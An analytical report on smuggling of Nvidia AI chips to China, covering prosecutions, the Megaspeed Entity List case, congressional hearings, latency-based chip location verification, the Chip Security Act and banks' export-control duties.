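Investigators found a second batch of chips through the warehouses that handled such goods. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a BIS special agent's sworn statement, describes how agents traced a Houston company's purchase in March 2025 to a logistics firm in New York. In May, the firm's representative told them about pallets waiting in New Jersey and "engineers" who came to inspect each shipment. An undercover agent visited the warehouse on 12 May and watched two workers cover Nvidia labels with labels for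 "Sandkyan", apparently an invented brand. One of the workers told him this was for "export purposes".

The relabeling was aimed at the export declaration, which an exporter must file with the US government for goods worth $2,500 or more and for any goods that need a license. From March to May 2025, a New York shipping company filed declarations for "adapters" bound for a freight facility near Toronto's airport. The company stated that the goods needed no license and left the classification number blank. The blank field evidently did not stop the shipments, since the filings continued for two months. The American seller named on the forms had an address in Colorado, where agents found a co-working space and nobody who knew of the seller.

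BIS detained 91 boards with eight H200 chips each, along with older chips and servers, worth $30.3 million in total. The intended recipients believed an undercover agent had stolen the goods, and one of them arranged a $1 million payment to get the goods back. Benlin Yuan, the president of a Virginia company with a Beijing parent, allegedly sent employees to inspect the goods before the payment and later discussed what false story to tell BIS. Fanyue Gong, a New York resident, allegedly hired the workers who changed the labels. In December 2025, both men were in custody and neither had been convicted.

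The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026) points out that on the day prosecutors announced the operation, President Trump said Washington would let Nvidia sell H200s to China. Ganjei had just told reporters that the chips could be used to design weapons and operate drones. Five weeks later, the H200 became eligible for case-by-case licensing. Exporting it without a license remained a crime, but prosecutors may find it harder to persuade a judge that smuggling it gravely threatens the country.

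### Shipments that needed no license

Prosecutors allege that Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer near Los Angeles, sold more than $300 million worth of servers to buyers in China in 2023 and 2024, and told the manufacturers that the users were in Malaysia and Singapore. The United States required no license for sales to users in those two countries, so no official reviewed the sales before the servers left. A grand jury indicted Lui for conspiring to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiring to launder money, and agents arrested him two days later, on 1 October 2026.

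The orders looked ordinary. For example, the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) reports that Lui ordered 27 servers with H100 chips for about $7.6 million, or roughly $281,000 each, which is well within the normal price range. A packing list showed the servers going to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, an alleged accomplice emailed a Malaysian government official that all 27 had gone to China. If that is true, someone in Malaysia's government had information that the American manufacturer lacked.

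The indictment draws on emails and bank records. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. Shipping companies don't usually pay for the goods they carry. Prosecutors brought the charges about two years after those payments, and by then the buyers could have used the chips for much of their working life. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* reports that prosecutors asked the court to detain Lui without bail because he might flee.

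Since 19 November 2026, a sale to a Malaysian or Singaporean company has needed a license. A buyer can still put a false end user on a license application, but BIS now has a chance to check the claim before delivery. The seller must also disclose the transaction to the government, whereas before it could keep the buyer's paperwork in its own files.

Taiwan has begun to prosecute exporters itself. In September 2026, Taiwanese authorities indicted nine people over the illegal export of Nvidia B300 chips to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. The B300 is newer and more powerful than any chip that BIS will consider case by case for export to China. Intermediaries can profit heavily from a system that sells in China for more than four times the international price. Taiwan can prosecute people whom American agents cannot arrest.

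### Papers, transit countries and advance notice

The sellers in these cases had paperwork naming a permitted buyer or destination. An invoice from the New Jersey warehouse, for instance, listed an Australian company as the buyer of 100 H200s and Australia as their destination. Such papers help hold someone responsible afterwards, but comparing them with the buyer's actual business reveals more. Hao Global had been dormant for a decade, and four people charged in Florida in 2025 allegedly traded through a company called Janford Realtor, as *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* (Maruccia, 2025) reports.

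Malaysia and Singapore also recur as transit countries, appearing in both the Houston and Los Angeles cases. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three more people with seeking millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California hardware company for shipment through Thailand, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*. The November rule now requires licenses for all three countries, but not for Taiwan or for Canada, where the New York shipping company sent its "adapters". Smugglers who lose one route will probably try others, and BIS can add a country only after it notices the new route.

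Inspections work much better without advance notice. Someone had to obtain the Super Micro replicas, move them to the warehouse and label them, so the defendants must have known inspectors were coming. In New Jersey, the workers did not know their visitor was an agent, and he saw the false labels within an hour. Unannounced visits are harder to arrange in Southeast Asia, where American officials have no powers of search. A seller can write the right to make unannounced visits into its contract, but it must then be willing to offend a large customer.

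Much of the evidence that prosecutors cite comes from the trail of goods, money and messages left after the sale. Nvidia said after Lui's arrest that its "work with law enforcement has led to prosecutions", but did not specify which ones. Penalties may do little to make up for late detection. Violating the Export Control Reform Act carries up to 20 years in prison, but *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports that a Californian court imposed a year and a day in June 2026. That is only one sentence, and judges have yet to decide the larger cases.

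### Megaspeed, an official Nvidia partner

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that grew out of a Chinese gaming business in 2023. Its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, according to a Bloomberg estimate in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. Bloomberg called Megaspeed the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Unlike Hao Global, it had a visible business and described itself as an official Nvidia cloud partner, so a routine identity check would probably have raised few concerns.

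The Commerce Department opened an inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring for diversion, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia put the company on its internal "no-sell" list the following month. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, and Singapore is conducting its own. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired a US law firm to review its compliance and count its chips.

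Investigators have to establish whether chips left the declared data centers for China. The presence of Chinese tenants alone would not prove this, because BIS had treated renting out computing capacity as outside the EAR until November 2026. The distinction between moving chips to China and renting out their capacity matters for a cloud company but not for a shell company, which has no machines to rent out.

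BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. The delay caused a dispute within the administration. Ten days before the listing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly complained that the Commerce Department had not yet listed the company, according to the Reuters report *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). He also asked whether Nvidia had known its client and made a "robust effort" to prevent leakage. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the department's handling of the case.

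Nvidia's no-sell list binds only Nvidia, whereas the Entity List also binds server makers, resellers and anyone else selling controlled goods. BIS reviews license applications for the seven companies under a presumption of denial, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). BIS listed Megaspeed's subsidiaries in Malaysia and Thailand by name, so they are covered whether or not the BIS rule on companies owned by listed parties is in force. The list also includes Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore that lent money to a Megaspeed company. Alibaba calls the listing "erroneous" and says Apex has never diverted restricted chips. BIS can list a company because of a risk of diversion, without proving that the company committed a crime.

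The scope of Megaspeed's listing is disputed. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, noticed that BIS had left out the usual footnote that extends a listing to foreign-made goods containing US technology. A BIS spokesperson replied that any export of advanced AI chips to Megaspeed without a license is now unlawful, wherever the chips are made. BIS seems to have the better argument on accelerators, because the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips already applies worldwide. The missing footnote could matter more for less powerful foreign-made parts.

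### Nvidia's checks and the December hearings

Nvidia has long described its customer checks as strict. Its spokesman John Rizzo said in November 2025 that a "rigorous" system covered even sales of older chips on secondary markets, Maruccia reports. He also said smuggled chips were of limited use in a large data center because Nvidia does not repair or support restricted products. But the Super Micro and Earthmade orders went to server manufacturers, so any check by Nvidia would have depended partly on what those manufacturers told it.

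Congress questioned Nvidia on three consecutive days in December 2026. On 1 December, chief executive Jensen Huang answered questions under oath for nearly 12 hours in a closed session with the leaders of two House committees. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reports that Democrat Gregory Meeks said Huang had acknowledged that some American AI chips had been diverted to China, which he had previously denied. Meeks added that Huang had not specifically said the chips were Nvidia's. Republican Brian Mast accused Huang of "willful blindness" and said he most often answered that he didn't know or didn't recall.

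The next day, the same lawmakers questioned Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, about who was responsible for export compliance. Meeks said Huang had pointed to Teter and Teter had said it "really wasn't him", as The Standard's *Nvidia lawyer says alleged Chinese spy sought job* (2026) reports. Mast compared Nvidia's controls to those of a company that makes chips for video games, but he also said Teter had described many customers and their ties to the Chinese government in detail. In another Reuters report, *Nvidia's top lawyer contradicts CEO Huang in interview, US lawmakers say* (2026), Republican John Moolenaar complained that Teter had failed to give clear answers on compliance. These are the lawmakers' own accounts of closed sessions, and both parties have political reasons to sound severe. If Mast is right about what Teter knew, though, Nvidia had useful information about its customers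 but no clear rule about who should act on it.

Huang told a public Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December that he did not think Nvidia had supplied restricted chips to any buyer it believed was sending them on to China or planned to, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026). He also said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips. Such beliefs would not necessarily protect Nvidia in court, because "knowledge" under the EAR can also cover what a seller deliberately avoided finding out. No court or agency has found that Nvidia deliberately avoided finding out about diversion.

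Lawmakers have also asked how close Nvidia was to its Chinese customers. *Nvidia Faces Intensified Congressional Scrutiny Over AI Chip Exports to China* (Seattle Chinese Times, 2026), which draws on Reuters, reports that congressional disclosures indicate Nvidia consulted Alibaba and ByteDance about the proposed license requirements for the H200. Both were prospective buyers of the chips that the rule was meant to control. Companies often consult customers about regulation, and it is unclear whether the advice affected the final rule.

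Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had appointed a chief compliance officer and a vice president of global intelligence, and that its board had set up a committee on national security and export controls. Nvidia also plans to verify the location of chips at some overseas cloud customers. A named officer would address Meeks's complaint that nobody was in charge. But Super Micro already had a compliance team, which had put the suspicious shipments on hold before executives allegedly intervened. Nvidia's new officer will need the authority to stop a large sale even when the people who arranged it object.

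## Can a chip be located after it is sold?

An official can check whether the 1,000 chips in the Malaysian order are still in Malaysia by comparing serial-number records, visiting the data center, hiding a tracker in the shipment or measuring how quickly the chips respond to a nearby server. Measuring response times is the newest method, and Congress may soon accept it as one way to meet a legal duty.

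| Method | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Serial-number records | Who declared having which chip | False or outdated papers |
| Physical inspection | Which machines are in the building that day | Costly, and the owner can stage it |
| Tracker in the shipment | Where the package travels | Smugglers can find it or repack the goods |
| Response time | That a running chip is within a certain distance | Works only while the chip is on and connected |

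### Records, inspections and trackers

Server makers record serial numbers, but no central registry tracks each chip from one owner to the next. BIS can look up quantities and end users in license applications and export filings. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that these filings show total past shipments, not what a data center holds today. BIS's general recordkeeping rules don't require inventory logs. However, validated end users, which are data centers with a special authorization, must keep such logs and report twice a year.

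Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS create a registry of serial numbers and owners. Resale would be its weak point, because chips often pass through small resellers in several countries, and a foreign reseller might not report a sale. Governments in transit countries can demand information that BIS cannot. Malaysia, which already required permits for exporting American AI chips, introduced a disclosure duty for data centers in November 2026.

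With a registry, BIS could pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. If half of an owner's 1,000 chips had gone to China, a request for five would include at least one missing chip about 97% of the time. Sending five would be a small burden, since a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center found that operators already replaced about 0.45% of them a year. If only a tenth of the chips were missing, BIS would have to request about 30 to be similarly confident of detecting it, and owners would have more reason to complain.

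An inspector on site compares a random sample of serial numbers with the owner's list. Labels alone are weak evidence, as the allegedly staged Super Micro inspection showed, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest having a running chip confirm its identity with its built-in cryptographic key. Inspection by live video is cheaper. An auditor can direct staff around the building and give unpredictable instructions, such as opening a particular rack, to make a fake feed harder to produce. Private auditors could do some of this work, but BIS has no system for accrediting them.

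Inspections work best for checking what an owner has declared. Avellar and Grunewald note that international nuclear inspectors relied heavily on visits to facilities, which contributed to their failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons program. Similarly, an inspector visiting a data center in Johor can find that chips are missing, but not where they went.

Investigators can hide a tracker, a small device with a satellite receiver and a mobile transmitter, in a shipment's packaging or inside a server. It may lead them to a warehouse that isn't listed in the shipping papers. But the tracker reports its own position, not the chip's, and repacking like that alleged in the Super Micro case would leave behind any tracker hidden in the original packaging.

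Satellite positioning is a poor way to monitor chips once they are in a data center, because the signal is often blocked there and is easy to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports that researchers built a device for about $200 that fakes the signal.

### How response time limits distance

A chip's location can be checked without a satellite signal by timing its replies to a server. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the basic exchange. A "landmark" server in a known place sends the chip a challenge, such as a new random number, over an encrypted connection. The chip signs the challenge with a private key that no other chip has and sends it back. The server checks the signature to confirm which chip replied, and measures how long the reply took. Nobody can prepare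 the answer in advance, because the number is different each time.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometers per second, or 200 kilometers per millisecond. The signal has to go to the chip and back, so the chip's distance from the server cannot be more than

200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, and the chip is within 1,000 kilometers.

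The chip may be much closer than the limit, because internet traffic takes detours, waits in queues and passes through equipment that takes time to process it. Every extra millisecond adds 100 kilometers to the limit. IAPS gives an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly more than between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is around nine times as far from Seoul. A server can reduce the effect of queues by repeating the measurement, typically 20 times, and using the shortest result, but this does not help if the traffic always takes a detour.

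For this reason, the method is better at ruling places out than at pinpointing a chip. In an example from IAPS, a server in Osaka tests a chip that its owner says is in Tokyo. If the chip is in Tokyo, the signal takes 4.665 milliseconds one way, so the chip must be within 933 kilometers of the server and is very unlikely to be in China. If the owner has resold the chip to a company in Shanghai, the signal takes 24.24 milliseconds, so the chip could be anywhere within 4,848 kilometers, a range that includes both Japan and China. A slow reply therefore doesn't prove that the chip has left Japan, but it does give officials a reason to investigate.

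It is fairly easy to confirm that a chip in Malaysia is not in China. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip that responds to a Singapore server within 19 milliseconds is not in China. A data center in Johor, just across the strait, should respond well within that time. This is much harder in Taiwan, which is less than 200 kilometers from the Chinese coast. Even with a server in the same city as the chip, the response would have to arrive in under 2 milliseconds to rule out China.

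Using several servers narrows the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them. The servers can also measure delays among themselves to learn how response time relates to distance in their region. An unsigned implementation note, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, cites research with a median error of less than 100 kilometers. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the research center CSET estimates a precision of about 20 miles (32 kilometers) at best. Either level of precision is enough to identify the country in most cases, but not the building.

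### Keys, firmware and ways to cheat

For this to work, the manufacturer has to give each chip a unique secret key and store it where the owner cannot read it. The chip's firmware (its built-in control software) also has to be able to sign challenges. Most accelerators cannot run the exchange themselves, so the server's ordinary processor handles the connection and passes on the signed messages. The owner has to let this traffic through the firewall.

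IAPS thinks the security hardware in existing Nvidia and AMD chips would probably be enough for location checks after a firmware update, and Avellar and Grunewald report a rudimentary prototype for the H100. They estimate that the firmware would cost less than $1 million and the landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is very little for a company of Nvidia's size.

A smuggler can easily slow down a chip's replies, but this only enlarges the area where the chip might be, and it doesn't help if officials treat every reply above a set time as a failed check. Speeding replies up is more useful because it makes a distant chip seem closer than it is. A smuggler could do this by leasing "dark fibre", unused cable that avoids the detours of the public internet. IAPS estimates that a line over the roughly 100 kilometres from Kaliningrad in Russia to Gdańsk in Poland would cost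 $7,800 to $117,000 a month.

But a signal in dark fibre still cannot exceed the simple limit of 200 kilometers per millisecond, which is the speed of light in fibre. Officials have to choose between a more precise estimate and a limit that is harder to cheat. An even safer calculation would use the speed of light in a vacuum, in case a smuggler sends the signal by radio. A chip that replied in 10 milliseconds could then be anywhere within 1,500 kilometers. IAPS warns that perhaps more than half of honestly declared chips would fail this stricter test.

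Stealing the key would be more damaging. A smuggler who extracted it could put it in a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur, which would send fast, correctly signed replies while the chip ran in Shenzhen. Without the key, the computer would have to forward each challenge to the real chip, which would delay the replies. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access may be able to extract such keys. They propose identifying chips by hardware "fingerprints" instead, a method that achieved up to 100% accuracy in small tests.

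James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute replies in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) that Nvidia's key is very small, located on the chip itself and difficult to remove. Extracting thousands of keys one by one would be slow, but a software flaw that exposed them all would make that unnecessary. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that stronger physical protection for the key would make location checks much more trustworthy than on existing chips.

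IAPS accepts that a determined state could defeat the system and compares it to a spam filter, which is useful even though skilled senders get past it. This argument is reasonable if the usual smuggler is a shell company with a rented warehouse, but weaker if the final data center is run by a large Chinese technology company that can assign engineers to defeat the system.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

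On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neocloud providers outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Customers could previously choose whether to install it. The software uses server data and response times to assess whether chips are where they should be (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*).

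TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says that Nvidia will use software to confirm the identity and location of chips during BIS inspections, and will also make its own site visits. The software covers more than 100,000 data center chips, a small fraction of the world's stock. Nvidia has not announced when the requirement will start or any penalties for ignoring it.

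According to Nvidia's technical description, a small program on each server collects data, and the chip signs a record of its firmware and settings for an Nvidia service to check. This signed check works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on Hopper, which includes the H100 and H200. For the chips that Hsu admitted smuggling, Nvidia would have to rely more on what the owner's server reports.

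The requirement also leaves out many of the buyers in recent smuggling cases. A shell company that orders through a reseller is not a neocloud partner and has no reason to install the software. A location check cannot detect prohibited renting either, because a barred company can rent H100s in Johor while every chip stays where its owner said it would be.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would cover more than one manufacturer's partners. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it on 9 May 2025, and a bipartisan group led by Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced the House version, H.R. 3447, on 15 May. The Senate version is S. 1705, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill.

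The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House bill on 26 March 2026. The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* records the vote as 42–0 and lists passage by the House and the Senate as still pending.

Supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress reliably passes. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported on 11 November that the Senate's version already contained it. On 23 November, Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, still described the Senate's chip restrictions as a proposed amendment and noted that the House-passed version had nothing comparable.

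House and Senate leaders have since agreed to include the act in the final defence bill, according to unnamed sources cited by Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent they needed, agreed on 3 December. At that point the act was likely to become law, but negotiators had not released the final text and Congress had not passed the bill.

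The act may not require chips to report their location. Under the committee's version, the Commerce Department would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips, but could choose among several kinds. An earlier draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lists on-site audits, response-time checks through a landmark server, and certification by American companies that keep continuous control of their chips. Commerce could in theory comply by relying on audits.

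Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's text calls only for "periodic" audits, which owners could prepare for. Rehman has no legal background, but the concern is sound, and Commerce could address it by requiring surprise visits in its own rules.

### Feasibility, sales and hidden functions

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says that Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could implement them, though never in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Now that Nvidia requires its own tracking software, the industry can hardly claim that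 tracking is infeasible in data centers that cooperate, but Nvidia has yet to show that the software works when a chip's owner tries to falsify its location.

Industry groups also fear that tracking would drive foreign buyers to competitors such as Huawei. Supporters expect the opposite, because Washington could allow more sales to countries like Malaysia if it could check that the chips stayed there. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that companies backing the bill dispute the predicted loss of sales, but some of them are tracking firms that would profit from the bill. The supporters' argument depends on BIS relaxing its rules in return for tracking. So far, the main exemption from the license requirement for Malaysia depends on the buyer's nationality, not on whether anyone can verify the chips' location.

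Some critics compare location verification to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government proposal that would have given officials access to encrypted communications. Chinese authorities have alleged that Nvidia's products contain backdoors and "kill switches", which Nvidia denies, according to the news aggregator Briefly's *Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location*. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, told AI Frontiers that a response-time check does not reveal what a customer does with a chip or exactly where the chip is. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a version that reveals less, in which the chip measures its own distance from the servers and reports only that it is in a permitted area.

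Nvidia has published the source code of the program that Fleet Intelligence runs on customers' servers, and says the program cannot change the servers' settings. Buyers can check this for the program but not for the chip's firmware. Their suspicion is understandable, because IAPS itself discusses slowing down or disabling chips that fail a location check. A foreign buyer may accept a simple response-time test and still worry about what a later firmware update could add.

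## What can banks see of a chip purchase?

Without an invoice, a bank that handles the payment for the 125 servers can't tell what the money buys. But it often knows where the buyer's money came from, which the seller doesn't.

### One payment through three banks

Suppose the Malaysian data center company pays the Taiwanese server maker $30 million. The two companies' banks probably hold no accounts with each other, so they use a correspondent bank, which keeps accounts for other banks and moves money between them. For payments in dollars, the correspondent is usually a large bank in New York, so American investigators can demand records of a sale between two Asian companies.

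The buyer's bank sends the payment instruction as an electronic message with the names of the payer, the payee and their banks, along with the amount, currency and date. The payer can say what the money is for in an optional memo line, usually of up to 140 characters. An invoice number with no description of the goods is a normal entry.

| Bank | What it knows | What it would have to ask for |
|---|---|---|
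| Buyer's bank, Kuala Lumpur | The buyer's declared owners and business, and who supplied the $30 million | The invoice and the delivery address |
| Correspondent bank, New York | Names, amount, date and memo line | Almost everything else, by way of the other two banks |
| Seller's bank, Taipei | The seller's business and usual customers | Who will receive and use the servers |

The buyer's bank can see the most. If a company in Shenzhen sent the buyer $30 million a week before the purchase, that transfer and the payment to the seller appear in the same account. The New York bank may have handled both transfers, but it has no file on the buyer and no particular reason to connect them. The seller's bank sees a data center company paying a server maker, which is what it would expect.

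Banks learn much more if the buyer pays by letter of credit. The buyer's bank promises to pay the seller once the seller presents papers, typically an invoice, a packing list and a transport document. Bank staff compare the papers with the terms of the credit before they release the money, so they read the model, the quantity, the route and the consignee. They do not inspect the servers, and a consistent set of false papers will satisfy them.

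Letters of credit can also hide the end user. *FinCEN and the U.S. Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security* (2023), a joint notice to banks, warns of purchases in which the documents name the issuing bank as consignee and omit the end user. A bank may legitimately want the goods consigned to it as security for its money, so the missing end user is the stronger warning sign.

A smuggler has little reason to use a letter of credit, because an ordinary wire is cheaper and nobody reads the invoice. Honest companies that trust each other prefer wires for the same reasons. The notice does cover one common form of trade without a letter of credit, in which the seller ships first and the buyer pays later. It lists these payments as a warning sign if they involve a known transit country or if the memo line mentions sensitive technology, though a smuggler can leave the memo line blank.

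### Four duties

Banks have to know their customers, report suspicious activity, enforce sanctions and avoid taking part in export violations. The first duty begins when a company opens an account. Since 2018, American banks have had to identify each person who owns at least 25% of the company and one person who controls it. They also ask what the company does, so that they can compare its later transactions with its answer.

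A US bank must file a suspicious activity report if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that a transaction furthers a crime or has no apparent lawful purpose. FinCEN and the Bureau of Industry and Security specify that this duty covers suspected evasion of export controls. The bank must keep the supporting documents for five years and give them to investigators on request. It usually has 30 days to file, and filing does not stop the payment.

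A bank may not reveal that it has filed a suspicious activity report, and some banks concluded that they should say as little as possible to the customer. In September 2026, FinCEN and four banking regulators clarified that a bank may still ask about the purpose of a transaction and the source of the money, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). In a chip purchase, these are the most important questions, because the answers are usually on an invoice that the bank has not seen.

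Sanctions law is stricter than export control law. If a party to the payment is on the Treasury's list of blocked persons, the bank has to freeze or reject the payment whatever it is for. The Entity List restricts the supply of goods to a company, but the company can still hold a bank account and pay its rent. A bank that finds a customer on the Entity List therefore still has to find out whether the payment is for controlled goods.

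The fourth duty comes from General Prohibition 10 of the EAR, which forbids anyone to finance or otherwise service an item subject to the EAR while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur in connection with it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) says this applies to banks wherever they are, including the bank in Kuala Lumpur. "Knowledge" has the same broad meaning for banks as for exporters. A bank must report a violation it suspects, and must refuse the business if it knows of a violation.

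### Alerts, keywords and the 2024 guidance

FinCEN and BIS began asking banks to look for export violations after Russia invaded Ukraine. They issued joint alerts about Russia in June 2022 and May 2023 (FinCEN, 2023). The agencies asked banks to mark related reports with the keyword FIN-2022-RUSSIABIS so that investigators could find them. According to Miller & Chevalier, the second alert covered semiconductors and simple goods that Russia could use, and gave more general advice on evasion.

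The joint notice of 6 November 2023 extended this system to the rest of the world with a second keyword, FIN-2023-GLOBALEXPORT. It asks banks to read any available description of the goods and names AI chips and graphics processors among the technologies to look for. Its warning signs include:

- The goods do not fit the buyer's line of business.
- The buyer has little or no presence on the web.
- The ultimate consignee appears to be a mail center, trading company or logistics company.
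- The buyer pays far more than the market price.
- The payment comes from a company in a likely transit country.
- At the last minute, a payment due from a country of concern comes through a different country or company.

A missing website is weak evidence because many honest trading companies don't have one, and according to the notice, no single sign is proof. Overpayment is a better clue, but an American bank may never see it. Earthmade allegedly ordered H100 servers from the manufacturer at an ordinary price, and any premium paid by a Chinese buyer would appear only in payments further down the supply chain.

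Matthew Axelrod, then head of export enforcement at BIS, said the new keyword would "enable even more BIS investigative and Entity List actions", according to Export Compliance Daily's *New Joint Alert With FinCEN Will Result in More Export Enforcement Leads* (2023). The law firm Arnold & Porter (2023) warned banks that a grand jury subpoena might follow an export-related report.

The 2023 notice says the two Russia alerts succeeded in generating reports, but gives no figures. FinCEN has published such figures for other crimes. It counted 33,904 reports on suspected digital asset investment scams between September 2023 and December 2025, involving about $12.7 billion, according to Morrison Foerster. A similar count for FIN-2023-GLOBALEXPORT would show how often banks use the keyword. Judging the keyword's value would also require knowing how many investigations began with a bank's report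 and how many only used one later.

In October 2024, BIS recommended that banks check customers against its lists before opening an account and regularly afterwards, to avoid violating General Prohibition 10. It said a bank that finds a listed customer should ask whether the customer trades in goods subject to the EAR and, if so, have the customer certify that it has adequate controls.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says banks should review payments for warning signs after sending them. It does not expect them to check every payment beforehand, because they rarely have enough information. A warning sign found in a review can give the bank "knowledge" about the same customer's next payment. BIS says a bank risks liability if it continues to serve a customer who, for example, refuses to name the end user or shares an address with a company on the Entity List, unless the bank can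 resolve the concern.

This works reasonably well against a smuggler who places repeated orders, as Hsu did for months, but it does nothing against a shell company that makes one large purchase and disappears.

BIS recommends that banks check names in real time for cross-border payments that probably relate to exports, but only against its most serious categories. These include companies whose Entity List entries have a footnote that extends the restrictions to certain foreign-made goods. Megaspeed's entry reportedly lacks the usual footnote. If so, a bank following the 2024 guidance would apparently have no special reason to hold a payment from Megaspeed, although it should find the name in its regular customer checks.

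Davis Polk's *BIS guidance expands export control compliance expectations for financial institutions* notes that BIS adopted no new regulation but implied that banks must do significantly more. Winston & Strawn's *BIS Releases Six-Page Guidance Statement to Financial Institutions Regarding Best Practices* (2024) says that most financial institutions knew sanctions and money-laundering rules well but had only basic measures for export controls.

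Since then, prosecutions involving AI chips have given banks more specific examples. In August 2025, prosecutors charged two people who ran ALX Solutions, a California company founded 20 days after BIS began requiring licenses for the chips it allegedly exported. Morrison Foerster reports that ALX received about $1 million from a company in China, while its shipping papers named companies in Singapore and Malaysia. The bank could see the payment and the freight company could see the shipping papers, but someone would have to compare the two to notice the mismatch.

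### Janford Realtor

Janford Realtor LLC was registered as a real estate business in Tampa, Florida. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), it never took part in a real estate transaction. Prosecutors allege that its owners, Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, and two other men used the company to buy Nvidia chips and export them to China through Malaysia and Thailand between September 2023 and November 2025.

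The indictment describes four exports. The first two allegedly brought 400 A100 chips to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the other two, which involved ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100 chips and 50 separate H200s. The group allegedly received more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China. Maruccia reports that Janford paid about $2 million to a company owned by Brian Raymond, one of the four defendants. According to *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs* (Gerut, 2025), the company was a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia chips.

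FOX 13's *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China* reports that US Attorney Gregory Kehoe asked why a realty company was sending graphics processors to Malaysia and Thailand. Kehoe had the shipping records, but a bank would have seen only some of the facts, and most of those had an innocent explanation.

| What a bank could have noticed | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|
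| Wires from China to a Florida real estate company | Chinese clients are buying homes |
| No commissions, deposits or payments to title companies | The business is new or slow |
| Large payments to an electronics company in Alabama | The owners have a second business |
| An office address that prosecutors call phony | The company uses a mailing address |
| An attempt in May 2025 to become "Janford AI Solutions Realty" | The owners are following a fashion |

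The amounts were also modest. The $3.89 million averaged about $150,000 a month over the 26 months of the alleged conspiracy, and a single house sale can involve more than that. The payments to the electronics company would have been the best clue, because they are hard to explain as part of selling houses. A bank that saw both those payments and the wires from China had good reason to ask for an invoice.

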